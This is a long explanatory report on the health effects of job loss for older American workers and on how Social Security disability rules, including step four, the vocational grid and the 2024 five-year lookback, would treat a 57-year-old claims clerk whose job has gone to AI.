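Salm's *Does Job Loss Cause Ill Health?* (2009) is closer to the clerk's situation because it covers Americans near retirement. Salm used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of people over 50, to examine those who lost jobs because their employer's business closed. He found no effect on a range of physical and mental health measures. Poor health was a common reason for leaving a job, however, and he concluded that unemployed people may be less healthy because illness causes job loss. Sullivan and von Wachter also list a Finnish closure study that found no rise in deaths, and Browning and Heinesen cite an earlier Danish one that found no significant rise in hospital stays for stress-related diseases of the circulatory and digestive systems.

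Part of the disagreement comes from sample size. Suppose a survey includes 500 people in their late fifties who lost jobs in closures, and 1% of people like them die each year. About 20 would die over four years even if job loss had no effect. An increase of a third would add about seven deaths, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. Salm measured health rather than deaths, which makes effects easier to detect, but few people in any survey lose a job because their employer closes. National registers, like the Danish one, include enough of these people to avoid the problem.

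The state of the economy seems to matter more. Noelke and Beckfield (2014), in *Recessions, Job Loss, and Mortality Among Older US Adults*, used the same American survey as Salm and studied people who were employed at ages 45 to 66 between 1992 and 2011. Those who lost a job in a recession had 1.6 times the death risk of those who did not lose one, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.3. Job loss in normal times or booms made no difference to the risk. Firms' choice of whom to lay off is unlikely to explain this. In good times they tend to let go of the workers they value least, who are probably less healthy than average, and this should make job loss look worse in booms, not in recessions.

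The other studies also fit the pattern of more harm when jobs are scarce. Browning and Heinesen found larger effects on deaths where local unemployment was high. Sullivan and von Wachter studied men who lost their jobs during a severe recession in Pennsylvania, and they say their results may overstate the typical effect for this reason. Salm's survey began in 1992, so his data include the long expansion of the 1990s. A study set entirely in good times may understate the health risk for someone who loses a claims job in the weak hiring of late 2026.

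### Heart disease and mental illness

Heart and circulatory disease accounts for more than half of the extra deaths among the Danish men in the first four years, yet their hospital stays for it barely rose. Eliason and Storrie's *Job loss is bad for your health* (2009) found no increase in hospital stays for heart attacks or strokes over 12 years. Browning and Heinesen suggest that the stress of losing a job may mostly affect men who would have had a heart attack anyway, by making it more serious. Many people also die before they reach a hospital, so they never appear in its records.

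Using the Health and Retirement Study, Gallo and colleagues (2006) found that older Americans who lost a job late in their careers had more than twice the risk of a heart attack, and of a stroke, over ten years as those who did not. But the study relied on people's own reports and included ordinary layoffs, so some of these people may already have been unwell when their employers let them go. Job loss probably makes heart disease deadlier for a few vulnerable people, but it is less certain that it causes heart disease in healthy people.

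The evidence on mental health is more consistent, though not unanimous. The suicide figures in the Danish table reflect few cases. In the first four years, 35 of the 33,070 displaced men killed themselves, compared with about 19 expected from the comparison group. Hospital stays for mental illness were more common, affecting 1.1% of displaced men over four years and 0.8% of the others. A similar Swedish study found no increase among men. But most people with depression never go to hospital for it, so hospital records include only the most severe cases. Chan and colleagues conclude from a large body of research that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health, and that the damage grows the longer unemployment lasts. Day-to-day mood may hold up better, because people without jobs have more time for things they enjoy.

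### Memory and thinking after leaving work early

Losing a job in one's fifties may also speed up the decline in memory and thinking that comes with age. Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner (2026), in *Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?*, faced the usual problem that people whose minds are failing tend to stop working. They got around it by using changes in local demand for workers, which do not depend on any one person's memory. For each local labor market $z$ they predicted employment growth as

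$$\hat g_z = \sum_i s_{iz}\, g_i$$

where $s_{iz}$ is the share of local jobs in industry $i$ at the start and $g_i$ is that industry's national growth. If car plants provide 20% of an area's jobs and the national car industry shrinks by 10%, the formula predicts a 2% fall in local employment from that industry alone.

A study using Health and Retirement Study data from 1996 to 2018 found that falls in local demand for workers led to lower scores on tests of memory and thinking, mostly among men aged 51 to 64. *Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline* (2026), a column about the study, reports that men's employment rate falls by 18 percentage points between the ages of 51 and 61. It estimates that halving that fall would raise the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation, about as much as the average man loses over those ten years.

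This effect is surprisingly large. If keeping nine more men in every 100 at work raises the average score of all 100 by a tenth of a standard deviation, each of the nine must gain about 1.1 standard deviations, or roughly 11 times the normal decline over the decade. Work might protect some men that much, but it seems more likely that a shrinking local economy also harms people who keep their jobs, through lower pay, worry or worse local services. In that case, the formula's estimate of the harm from job loss would include some damage that comes from living in a declining place.

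The results also do not extend to women. The industries that employ most women vary less from place to place, so local demand barely predicts whether women work, and the method cannot measure the effect for them. Research on later retirement does cover women. According to Newswise's *Postponed retirement slows cognitive decline*, Lorenti, Hale and Bijlsma of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research found that working until 67 slowed cognitive decline regardless of sex, education or occupation. Studies of changes in pension ages have had similar results. But this research answers a different question, because someone who retires at 62 instead of 67 has usually had time to plan for it, unlike a clerk who loses her job at 57.

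Kouchekinia and colleagues cannot tell whether work protects the mind through mental effort, social contact or simply having somewhere to be. The answer matters for the clerk, because home care would give her conversation and a schedule but little of the reading and calculation that claims work required. In an interview for Rogelberg's *Economists have found an answer to slowing cognitive decline* (2026), Neumark called for flexible hours and phased retirement to keep people working longer, which would help whichever explanation is right.

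### Lost income

Among the Pennsylvania men who kept working, earnings fell by about 40% in the first year and were still about 15% lower 11 years after the layoff. Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that, across all the men, 10% lower average earnings went with a 5% higher risk of death. On that basis, the lasting fall in pay accounts for between half and three quarters of the long-run increase in deaths, and less stable earnings for roughly another fifth. Once they controlled for the change in each man's pay, losing the job itself had no clear additional effect in the long run.

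The same relationship implies that the clerk, who would earn 28% less in home care, would have about a 14% higher risk of death. Roughly five or six of every 1,000 American women her age die each year, so this would mean less than one additional death a year for every 1,000 women like her. Even that may be too high, because the link between lost pay and deaths was often 40% to 50% weaker when Sullivan and von Wachter compared groups of workers instead of individuals. All their data also came from men. They warn that the relationship doesn't prove low pay causes deaths, since depression after a layoff could both reduce a man's earnings and shorten his life.

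### Health insurance before 65

Most American workers get health insurance through an employer, so the clerk has to find another source for the eight years until Medicare. The federal law COBRA lets her stay on her old employer's plan for up to 18 months if the firm has at least 20 workers. She must pay the full premium plus 2%, and the average premium for one person in 2025 was more than $9,000 a year. She can also buy a plan on the public marketplaces, where subsidies depend on household income and stop at about four times the poverty line. Her husband's income may put the household above that limit, though she may be able to join his plan at work.

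A displaced worker with almost no income may qualify for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. But in most of the ten states that never expanded the program, a childless adult with no earnings usually gets neither Medicaid nor a subsidy for private insurance. From January 2027, the other states are due to require most adults who gained coverage through the expansion to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, unless they are too ill. Someone who spends her days applying for jobs could fail to meet that requirement. People who receive Social Security Disability Insurance get Medicare before 65, but generally only after two years on the benefit.

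Sullivan and von Wachter had no data on insurance, so they could not measure the effect of losing it. Deaths also rose in Denmark and Sweden, where everyone has health coverage, so lost insurance cannot be the whole explanation, but it is probably part of it in the United States. Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2021), in *Medicaid and Mortality*, studied low-income Americans aged 55 to 64 and found that annual deaths fell by about 9% in states that expanded Medicaid, compared with states that did not. A gap in coverage can also limit the jobs a worker can do. Physical therapy or a new knee might let the clerk stand for a whole shift, but without insurance she is likely to put off treatment and look only for jobs she can do sitting down.

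### Stress and lost routine

Deaths are highest in the first year after a job loss, before low pay has had time to harm health. Sudden stress explains this timing better than money does. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which job loss raised levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, and of a protein linked to inflammation.

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that work gives people a daily structure, contact with others, status, regular activity and a shared purpose as well as pay, and that losing these is what makes unemployment so distressing. David Fryer replied that the main problem is poverty, which leaves people unable to plan or control their lives. An Australian study of unemployed people tested both ideas. It found that financial strain was the strongest predictor of distress, but status, daily structure and shared purpose mattered too. Social contact did not, perhaps because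 many people without jobs still see friends and family.

Status may matter most for people close to retirement. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people often become more satisfied with their lives when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. At that age, people are no longer expected to work. Someone who loses a job at 64 can call themselves retired and may suffer little, while someone who loses one at 57 faces years of explaining why they are not working. Calling oneself retired does not help everyone, though. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced out, and they report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even after researchers account for differences in income and earlier health.

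### From steelworkers to claims clerks

About 80% of the displaced men in Pennsylvania had worked in manufacturing, and steel accounted for 29% of the total. They are therefore a poor match for office workers, although the long-run effect on deaths was not measurably different for men from other industries. The Danish men are a closer match, since more than a third worked in services or finance. But they include many kinds of service worker, and Browning and Heinesen's main estimates don't separate them.

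No large study has yet measured illness or deaths after the white-collar layoffs of 2025 and 2026. Death records take years to accumulate, and many of the people affected are still looking for work. *Mortality, Morbidity, and Occupational Decline* examines the shrinking of whole occupations, which is a closer parallel to AI than the closing of one employer. People whose occupations declined spent about 5% more days in hospital each year. Chan and colleagues expect AI to be harder on health than an ordinary recession if it removes whole categories of jobs, because people would spend longer out of work. Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs already seem to take about a month longer than others to find new work.

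Office workers are probably in better health than steelworkers when they lose their jobs. But steelworkers who lost their jobs also got away from the heat, dust and injuries of the mill, which may have hidden some of the harm from the job loss. Office workers may instead move to jobs that are harder on their bodies.

The short-run risks to mental health probably apply to office workers too, because they appear in several countries and in Denmark's mix of industries. The long-run rise in deaths probably matters less for someone who is 57, and the Swedish results suggest it may not apply to women at all, at least in a country with universal health coverage. A clerk who becomes depressed while looking for work may no longer be able to concentrate well enough for even a seated job, and having depression as well as knee problems could affect whether she qualifies for disability benefits.

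## How US disability rules treat an older worker whose desk job has gone

The claims clerk would probably not get disability benefits for her knee problems alone. The Social Security Administration denies SSDI to anyone who can still do a job they held in the past five years, even if no employer offers that job any more. A 57-year-old warehouse worker with the same knee problems would probably qualify, because he can no longer do his old job and the agency assumes that people his age struggle to switch to another. The clerk's result could change if she developed depression after the layoff, or once she had been out of the job for five years.

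### Coverage and the five steps

SSDI covers only people with a recent work record. Under the Social Security Administration's *Disability Insured Status* rules, a worker generally needs credit for at least 20 of the past 40 quarters (five of the past ten years). If the clerk worked steadily until the layoff and never works again, her coverage ends about five years later, when she is 62. After that she can get benefits only by proving that her disability began while she was covered.

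Earlier gaps in work shorten this period. Suppose she had worked for five years, spent three at home caring for her mother, and then returned to work for two years before the layoff. She would have credit for 28 of the past 40 quarters. Each new quarter without work would replace one of the oldest credited quarters, so her coverage would end after two years. In 2025, earnings of $7,240 were enough for a full year's credit, so she could keep her coverage by making one home care visit each weekday, which would pay $13,100 a year.

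People without coverage can apply for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which has the same medical test but pays only people with very little income and savings. SSI payments average about $9,000 a year, compared with $19,000 for SSDI, according to a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Wasserman Schultz (2025).

State agencies make the first decision on each claim by working through five questions. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025).

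| Step | Question | What the answer leads to | Share of SSDI refusals, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does she earn more than a set amount ($1,620 a month in 2025)? | Yes: refusal | Not counted |
| 2 | Does she have a severe condition that will last at least a year or end in death? | No: refusal | 21.9% |
| 3 | Is the condition as serious as those on an official medical list? | Yes: benefits | None |
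| 4 | Can she still do a job she held in the past five years? | Yes: refusal | 7.6% |
| 5 | Can she do any other work that exists in significant numbers? | Yes: refusal. No: benefits | 35.8% |

Most of the remaining refusals had other causes, such as missing medical evidence. The agencies approved 34.6% of SSDI claims at the first decision in 2022. About half of all approvals came at step three and nearly all the rest at step five. Applicants also need savings to live on while they wait, since a first decision took 204 days on average in October 2025, according to AARP's *Social Security Drops Planned Changes to Disability Rules*.

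The clerk could be turned down at step one, before anyone assessed her knees. If she worked 25 hours a week in home care, she would earn about $1,800 a month, which is over the earnings limit. If she made one visit each weekday, she would earn about $1,100 a month and remain eligible.

If the clerk is not working, she passes step one, and arthritis that limits her to two hours of standing would probably count as severe at step two. It would match the medical list at step three only if it were much worse, roughly enough that she needed a walker or two canes. The agency then assesses her "residual functional capacity", the most she can still do for eight hours a day, five days a week. Social Security's rulings describe sedentary work as about six hours of sitting and no more than about two of standing or walking, while a full range of light work requires about six hours of standing or walking.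 She can lift 20 pounds, the most that light work requires under these rules, but her limit on standing keeps her at the sedentary level.

### Refused for a job that no longer exists

At step four, the agency compares the clerk's capacity with the demands of her old job, both as she did it and as employers generally require it. If she can do either version, the agency finds her not disabled, whatever her age or schooling. Claims work requires little standing and she can still sit all day, so the agency denies her application at this step.

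A worker who can still do her old desk job can be denied disability benefits even if her employer has given the work to an AI system. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003) settled this question. Pauline Thomas worked as an elevator operator for six years until her job disappeared in 1995. She applied for benefits at 53, citing heart disease and trouble with her neck and back. A Social Security judge found that she could still operate an elevator. Thomas replied that hardly any such jobs remained, but the Court ruled that the agency did not have to consider this.

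The dispute was over a sentence in the law under which a person is disabled only if she can do neither her "previous work" nor "any other kind of substantial gainful work which exists in the national economy". A federal appeals court held that the old job, too, must still exist. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Scalia wrote that a phrase like "which exists" normally applies only to the words just before it. He gave the example of parents who tell their son not to throw a party or do anything else that damages the house. If the son throws a party, he can't escape punishment by showing that the house is undamaged.

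Scalia also argued that, because most people who can do their old job can do some other job, asking about the old one is a quick substitute for the slower inquiry at step five. He conceded that the rule could hurt a severely disabled worker who had found a job he could manage, if that job then disappeared as the industry shrank. But he argued that the other reading would let a worker in a declining industry who could do no other work turn down his old job while it was still open and draw benefits instead.

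How fair this is to the clerk depends on what else she could do. If shops and clinics near her still hire receptionists, the shortcut gives the same answer as the full inquiry. But most seated jobs she could learn quickly are in offices, and AI can affect many of those at once. In the Thomas case, the Justice Department called it "unrealistic" to imagine someone who could do only her past job after that job had disappeared, but AI could put some former office workers in almost that position.

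The Social Security Administration's *Work which exists in the national economy* lists "technological changes in the industry" among the reasons for unemployment that do not make someone disabled, alongside a lack of local jobs and employers' hiring practices. Similar wording was in the regulations by 1961, before the case arose. The argument for this rule is that SSDI insures people against illness, while unemployment insurance covers job loss. But unemployment benefits usually run out within about six months, and the clerk may need ten years of income.

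The Court decided only that the law allows the agency's reading, not that the law requires it. The decision relied on a doctrine of deferring to agencies that the Court later abandoned in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), though it said earlier decisions based on the doctrine would stand. Congress could still change the result with a short amendment.

### The vocational grid

People who can't do their old jobs reach step five, where age starts to matter. The vocational grid, a set of tables dating from 1978, combines a person's remaining physical capacity with age, education and past work. When a person's circumstances match a row exactly, that row determines the outcome of the claim.

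The table below shows the results for a high school graduate who has done semiskilled or skilled work but has no skills that transfer to a job she can still do. The table comes from the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*.

| Age | Can do only sedentary work | Can do up to light work | Can do up to medium work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 49 | Not disabled | Not disabled | Not disabled |
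| 50 to 54 | Disabled | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 and over | Disabled | Disabled | Not disabled |

Transferable skills change every "Disabled" in the table to "Not disabled". These are skills from semiskilled or skilled work that a person could use in another job within her capacity. From age 55, if she is limited to sedentary work, her skills count as transferable only if the new job would require very little adjustment in tools, methods, setting or industry. From 60, the same rule applies to people who can do light work. Also from 60, people with no more than a sixth-grade education who have done only unskilled work can qualify under the grid even if they can still do medium work.

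A high school diploma from long ago makes little difference to a claim, but a person whose recent training leads directly into skilled work is "not disabled" at any age. A displaced worker who retrains for a desk job and can't get hired may therefore have weakened her claim to benefits.

Someone whose capacity falls between two grades doesn't match any row. A 52-year-old who can lift 20 pounds but stand for only four hours is between the sedentary row, which would give her benefits, and the light row, which would not, so the agency has to judge how much work is left that she can do. At 57 this hardly matters, because both rows lead to benefits if she has no transferable skills.

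### A warehouse worker with the same knees

Suppose a warehouse worker is also 57 and finished high school. His knees are as bad as the clerk's, and he too can sit all day but stand for only two hours. He has spent the past 20 years filling orders and loading pallets. Like the clerk, he reaches step four because he isn't working and his condition is severe but not on the medical list. The agency then finds that he can't do warehouse work, either as he did it or as employers generally require it. At step five it applies the grid's rules for high school graduates of 55 or over who are limited to sedentary work. Under those rules he gets benefits unless he has skills that he could use in a seated job with almost no adjustment.

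If the clerk's career earnings had averaged about what she made in 2024, SSDI would pay her roughly $2,000 a month. A refusal at 57 would cost her about $110,000 by 62, allowing for the five-month wait that applies to nearly everyone. If she then claimed her retirement pension early, it would be up to 30% smaller, or about $600 a month less for the rest of her life.

The system's logic is defensible, because the clerk can still do her old work with bad knees, while the man can do none of his. But her employer has eliminated her job, and neither of them can now stand through a shift in a shop. Step four treats them differently because of the work they did before their knees got bad.

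Depression could reverse the clerk's result. The agency also assesses mental abilities, such as remembering instructions and dealing with supervisors. If doctors documented a depression that lasted at least a year and limited her to simple, routine tasks, she could no longer do claims work. She would reach step five as a 57-year-old restricted to sedentary work, with skills she could no longer use, and would qualify for benefits under the grid. It would not matter if the layoff had caused the depression, because the agency considers only what she can still do.

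### Trying a physical job first

The clerk might reasonably take a shop job before thinking about benefits. Whether this affects her claim depends on how the Social Security Administration defines past work, a definition it changed in June 2024. It used to consider any job from the past 15 years. Under *SSR 24-2p* (2024), it now looks back five years from the date of its decision and ignores jobs that lasted fewer than 30 days.

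Suppose her last day at the claims job is January 31, 2027, and that summer she works in a shop for four months before her knees force her to quit. The shop job does little harm to her disability claim, because the agency may treat work of less than six months as an unsuccessful attempt if her condition ended it. But it doesn't help her either, because the agency can refuse her if she can still do any one of her past jobs, including claims work.

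It can keep doing so until the end of January 2032. A job counts even if only its last days fall within the five years. In an example from the Social Security Administration's manual for its adjudicators, a cashier's job counts even though only its last three weeks fall within the period.

After that date the agency no longer counts the claims job as past work. If she has spent the five years as a home care aide, in growing pain, and stops working at 62, her only past work is home care, which she can't do. Her skills from claims are too old to count, so she qualifies for benefits under the grid. A year earlier, the claims job would still have counted, and the agency would have refused her at step four without consulting the grid. Under the old rule, that job would have counted until 2042. The change therefore helps her, but only after five years on home care pay.

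If she does no work during those years, her SSDI coverage will run out at about the time the claims job drops out of the record. She would then need medical records showing that she was disabled before the coverage ended, and a person without health insurance may have few. Taking a seated job could set her back further. If she worked as a receptionist for three months at 60 and the employer then cut the position, the agency could deny her benefits because of that job until she was 65.

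In its *Intermediate Improvement to the Disability Adjudication Process* (2024), the Social Security Administration justified the shorter period by saying that skills fade, jobs change, and applicants struggle to remember what they lifted 12 years ago. It expected the change to add about 20,000 SSDI awards a year, an increase of roughly 4%, and $22.2 billion in SSDI benefits over ten years. Several commenters on the proposal pointed out that technology can eliminate a job within 15 years. The agency agreed that job demands change, but repeated that it doesn't ask whether a past job still exists.

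### An outdated list of occupations

At step five, unlike step four, the agency has to show that other work exists. Its main source is the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government list of more than 12,000 occupations. The Labor Department last updated it in 1991, and most entries date from 1977. ProPublica noted in October 2025 that the dictionary has an entry for pneumatic tube operators but none for web designers.

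The grid is based on even older data. Its rules assume about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, a count from a 1966 publication, and place about 85% of those jobs in machine trades and bench work, such as assembling small parts by hand. Many of those factory jobs have disappeared, and the largest groups of unskilled seated workers are now in offices, where their jobs are exposed to AI.

Many cases don't fit a row of the grid. The agency can deny such a claim by naming three occupations that the claimant could still do. In June 2024, it ruled out 114 occupations in the dictionary, including reptile farmer, as too rare to support a denial. It also required stronger evidence for 13 others that courts had questioned, such as addresser and nut sorter.

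Whether the loss of seated jobs to AI affects a refusal depends on how the agency made it. Refusals at step four don't change, because the agency never asks whether the applicant's past job still exists. Refusals that follow directly from a row of the grid don't change either, because the regulation itself establishes that the jobs exist. A 49-year-old with a high school diploma who can do only sedentary work would still be "not disabled" even if half the seated jobs in the country disappeared, unless the agency rewrote the rules.

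Applicants can challenge only the refusals that name particular occupations, and these challenges are hard to win. An occupation has to exist in "significant numbers" in the applicant's region or in several others, but the agency has never said how many that is. In *Gutierrez v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2014), a federal appeals court accepted 25,000 jobs nationwide, though it called the case close. The five largest groups of unskilled seated jobs, all in offices, have about 2.5 million workers. If AI eliminated nine in ten of these jobs, 250,000 would remain, ten times as many as the court accepted. It also doesn't matter whether anyone is hiring. The agency could therefore keep citing these occupations long after a 57-year-old had any real chance of getting into one.

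The agency has spent more than $300 million on a replacement for the dictionary, mostly on the Occupational Requirements Survey, the source of this report's figures on standing and lifting. By December 2025 it had set no date for using the new data to decide claims. The Congressional Research Service expects a switch to help some applicants and hurt others, because it would remove jobs that have disappeared and add jobs that the dictionary never listed. Even the new data could lag behind AI, because the agency has stretched the current round of the survey, which began in fiscal year 2023, to eight years to save money.

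### What the age thresholds reveal

Researchers can use the grid's age cutoffs as a natural experiment. A claimant who has just turned 55 when the agency decides her case is much like one a few months younger, but is more likely to get benefits. If their later outcomes differ, the benefits are the probable cause. The comparison isn't perfect, because some people wait for a birthday before they apply, and the agency can treat someone a few months short of a cutoff as if she had reached it.

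Chen and van der Klaauw (2008) used this approach in *The Work Disincentive Effects of the Disability Insurance Program in the 1990s*. They estimated that the labor force participation rate of SSDI recipients would have been at most 20 percentage points higher without benefits. The effect was even smaller for applicants whose cases were decided on age, education and past work. Most people who qualify under the grid would therefore not have worked even without benefits.

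Benefits protect these people's finances. In *Disability and Distress*, Deshpande, Gross and Su (2021) linked disability applications to records of bankruptcies, foreclosures and home sales. Financial trouble peaked around the time people applied. Among applicants near an age threshold, getting benefits cut the chance of bankruptcy within three years by about 30%, and homeowners' chance of foreclosure by about as much. If her claim failed, the clerk would face these risks without a salary.

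Gelber, Moore and colleagues (2023) studied deaths using a different feature of SSDI, the formula that sets the size of each payment, in *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives*. The formula replaces 90 cents of each dollar of average earnings up to a certain point and 32 cents after that, so people just below and just above that point have similar earnings but benefits that rise at different rates. Among lower-income recipients, an extra $1,000 a year reduced the annual death rate by between 0.18 and 0.35 percentage points. The upper figure would mean about three or four fewer deaths a year for every 1,000 people. They found no clear effect among people with higher earnings. The study covers people who already had benefits, so it doesn't show what happens to someone the agency refuses at 54.

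Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) found a larger effect on work in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* Some claims examiners approve more applicants than others, and applicants can't choose their examiner. For about 23% of applicants, the outcome depended on which examiner they got. Among these borderline applicants, employment two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher if they had not received benefits. The effect ranged from nothing for people with the most severe conditions to about 50 points for those with the least severe.

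The two results on work are compatible because borderline applicants of all ages include many people in their thirties and forties, who have more jobs open to them than a 55-year-old with a bad back and a history of manual work. Both studies also cover a period when seated jobs were easier to find than they may be after AI. If fewer such jobs exist, refusing benefits to older manual workers will return fewer of them to work than these estimates suggest and leave more of them with no income.

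None of this research describes the clerk well. The age thresholds affect only people who reach step five, so the studies that use them compare people who could no longer do their old jobs. Little is known about older office workers whom the agency refuses at step four because they could still do a job that has disappeared.

### The 2025 plan to reduce the weight of age

In 2025 the Trump administration prepared a rule that would have removed most of the grid's protection for older workers. It never published the draft, but ProPublica, citing four agency officials, reported that the main changes would have been to replace the dictionary with modern job data and to stop considering age almost entirely. The plan drew on a 2020 draft from Trump's first term, which would have raised the age at which education and past work start to matter from 50 to 55, according to the Center for American Progress.

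AARP reports that Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, a Washington research organization, expected changes like those in the 2020 draft to cut the share of new applicants who qualify for SSDI by up to 20%, and by up to 30% among people aged 50 and over. Even a 10% cut would deprive some 750,000 people of benefits for at least part of the following ten years. Nextgov's *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025) gives 500,000 for a cut of the same size, while ProPublica gives a range from 830,000 to 1.5 million. All these numbers are based on guesses about a rule that nobody outside the government had officially seen.

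The plan's supporters said the grid is based on an economy that no longer exists. Mark Warshawsky, who worked on the 2020 draft as a senior Social Security official, told Congress in 2023 that the rules assume a workforce with little education that does mostly physical labor and has little access to assistive technology. He also thought it unfair to treat a 50-year-old better than a 49-year-old. A senior administration official told ProPublica that workers in their fifties with physical injuries could move to more sedentary jobs.

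They have a point that the cutoffs are abrupt. Christopher Tincher, whom ProPublica interviewed, lost a leg to an infection from his job at a wastewater plant. The agency refused him benefits at 48, partly because of his age. He then delivered medical supplies on a prosthetic leg for seven years, often in pain. He applied again and qualified at 55, though by then he was in a wheelchair and losing his sight. His case could be used equally well to argue for easing the rule for people in their forties or tightening it for people in their fifties.

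Opponents pointed out that the law requires the agency to consider age. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Plans Deep Cuts to Social Security Disability Insurance* adds that people the agency turns down do badly when they try to return to work, especially if they are older. Many would spend their savings and claim reduced retirement benefits at 62. They would also lose the early access to Medicare that comes with SSDI.

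The two sides disagree most over whether an injured laborer of 55 could get a desk job. Age discrimination and a lack of office work in rural areas already made this doubtful in 2025, and AI makes it more doubtful. The plan would have steered older manual workers toward the seated, quickly learned office jobs that claims clerks and receptionists are in danger of losing. If there are fewer of these jobs, the grid's assumption that older people can't easily switch to seated work will become more accurate, although the data behind the grid are 60 years old. Several European countries have had easier disability rules for older claimants, and some have since tightened them.

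The administration gave up the plan in November 2025. On November 13, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told a group of disability advocates that the rule "isn't going to be happening", according to ProPublica. Five days later Frank Bisignano, the head of the Social Security Administration, confirmed this to Jason Turkish, a lawyer in the group. Neither the agency nor the White House announced it publicly. The agency's next list of planned rules, from July 3, 2026, has 15 items and does not include this rule, according to the Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agency could add it to a later list.

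The dropped rule would also have updated the list of jobs, a change both parties support. *Social Security Disability Needs New Data, Not New Policies* (2025), an opinion article in RealClearMarkets, called for the update without the policy changes. The agency could do this by adopting the new survey and leaving the age categories alone. It would then have to stop citing occupations that have vanished, which would help some applicants at step five but not the clerk, because the agency would still refuse her at step four.

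## When job loss leads to disability benefits

Losing a job makes older workers more likely to apply for disability benefits, even if their health has not changed. Coal busts, Chinese imports, plant closures and the Great Recession all raised applications, benefit payments or the number of people on benefits. Robots pushed some workers onto benefits in the 1990s and 2000s, but after about 2010 applications fell in the places that adopted the most robots, probably because machines took over strenuous work and more older people kept their jobs. AI threatens seated and remote jobs instead, so it may well increase applications, though no published data yet show this. The Social Security Administration would probably refuse many of the former desk workers who applied.

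### Working with a health condition until the job ends

Many people with serious conditions have jobs. Bloom, Dahl and Rooth (2026), in *Work from Home and Disability Employment*, estimate that about 9 million Americans aged 18 to 64 had a physical disability before the pandemic, such as serious difficulty seeing, hearing or walking. Their average age was 50. About 3.2 million of them were working, mostly full-time. Some can work because their job happens to suit their condition, and others because their employer has adjusted the work.

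Messel and Strand (2019) found that the median SSDI applicant applied 7.6 months after their condition began, and that applicants who kept working waited longer.

A layoff changes what an applicant has to give up. Because of the earnings limit, a full-time employee usually has to stop working to apply. In a simplified comparison, a person gains from applying if

$$pB > qW$$

where $p$ is the chance of an award, $B$ is the monthly benefit, $q$ is the chance that she would have a job if she didn't apply, and $W$ is the monthly pay in that job.

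Before the layoff, the clerk earned about $4,040 a month and her job seemed safe, so $q$, her chance of getting and keeping work, was 1. Her SSDI benefit would have been about $2,000 a month, so applying would have made no sense even if an award had been certain. Her knees are the same after the layoff, but suppose the best job she can now hope for is full-time home care at about $2,900 a month. If she has a 50% chance of getting and keeping that job, she gains from applying only if her chance of an award is above 73%. If she has a 25% chance, the threshold falls to 36%, which is roughly the average award rate for applications between 2005 and 2016.

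The comparison leaves out the months without income before a decision, which make applying less attractive, and the Medicare coverage that eventually comes with SSDI, which makes it more attractive. It also leaves out how long each income would last. Benefits usually continue until retirement age, while a home care job might last only until her knees give out.

Low-paid workers give up less by applying, because the benefit formula replaces a larger share of their pay. Someone who averaged $2,000 a month would get about $1,350, or 68% of that pay, compared with about half for the clerk.

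A layoff can raise applications for disability benefits more than it raises awards, because the agency, not the worker, decides who receives benefits. An unsuccessful application can also make it harder to find work. Vu and Yin cite a 2011 estimate that applicants who appealed as far as a hearing waited an average of about two years and three months. They could not do substantial work in that time without hurting their claims, so those who lost had a long gap in their work history to explain to employers.

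### Coal, imports, plant closures and the Great Recession

The best early evidence that job opportunities affect disability benefits comes from the coal industry. Coal prices soared in the 1970s and collapsed in the 1980s for reasons unrelated to miners' health. *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs* (Black, Daniel and Sanders, 2002) compared counties with and without large coal reserves in Kentucky, Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. When local earnings fell by 10%, SSDI payments rose by 3% to 4%, and SSI payments, which go to poorer people, rose by 4% to 7%. The response was much stronger when the change in earnings was permanent, which is the closer match if AI removes office jobs for good.

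The share of working-age adults on SSDI rose by 60% nationwide between 1984 and 2001, although health was improving. In *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*, Autor and Duggan (2003) attributed the rise to looser medical screening after a 1984 reform, weaker demand for workers with little education, and benefits that had grown relative to low wages. Together, these changes doubled the likelihood that high school dropouts who lost their jobs would leave the labor force. Because people on benefits don't count as unemployed, the changes also lowered the official unemployment rate by about half a percentage point.

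Chinese imports had a similar effect on factory towns. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured how much Chinese competition each local labor market faced between 1990 and 2007, based on what its factories made. For every $1,000 of additional imports per worker, annual SSDI payments rose by about $8 per resident. That was more than 30 times the increase of about 23 cents in payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers who lose jobs to imports.

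These three studies look at whole areas or states, so they can't show whether the people who lost jobs were the ones who went onto benefits. *The Effect of Plant Downsizing on Disability Pension Utilization* (Rege, Telle and Votruba, 2009) uses Norwegian records to follow individual workers whose workplaces closed between 1993 and 1998. In 1999, these workers were about 28% more likely to be on a disability pension than similar people at plants that had not shrunk. Everyone in Norway has health coverage, so a need for insurance does not explain the increase.

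The best evidence on both applications and awards comes from the Great Recession. *The Effect of Economic Conditions on the Disability Insurance Program* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2021) estimates that the recession led to nearly one million extra SSDI applications between 2008 and 2012. The Social Security Administration awarded benefits to 41.8% of these applicants, more than half of them only on appeal. Applicants drawn in by the recession had less severe conditions than the average applicant. About 9% qualified on medical grounds alone, and another 33% qualified because they had physical or mental limits and no skills they could use in other work.

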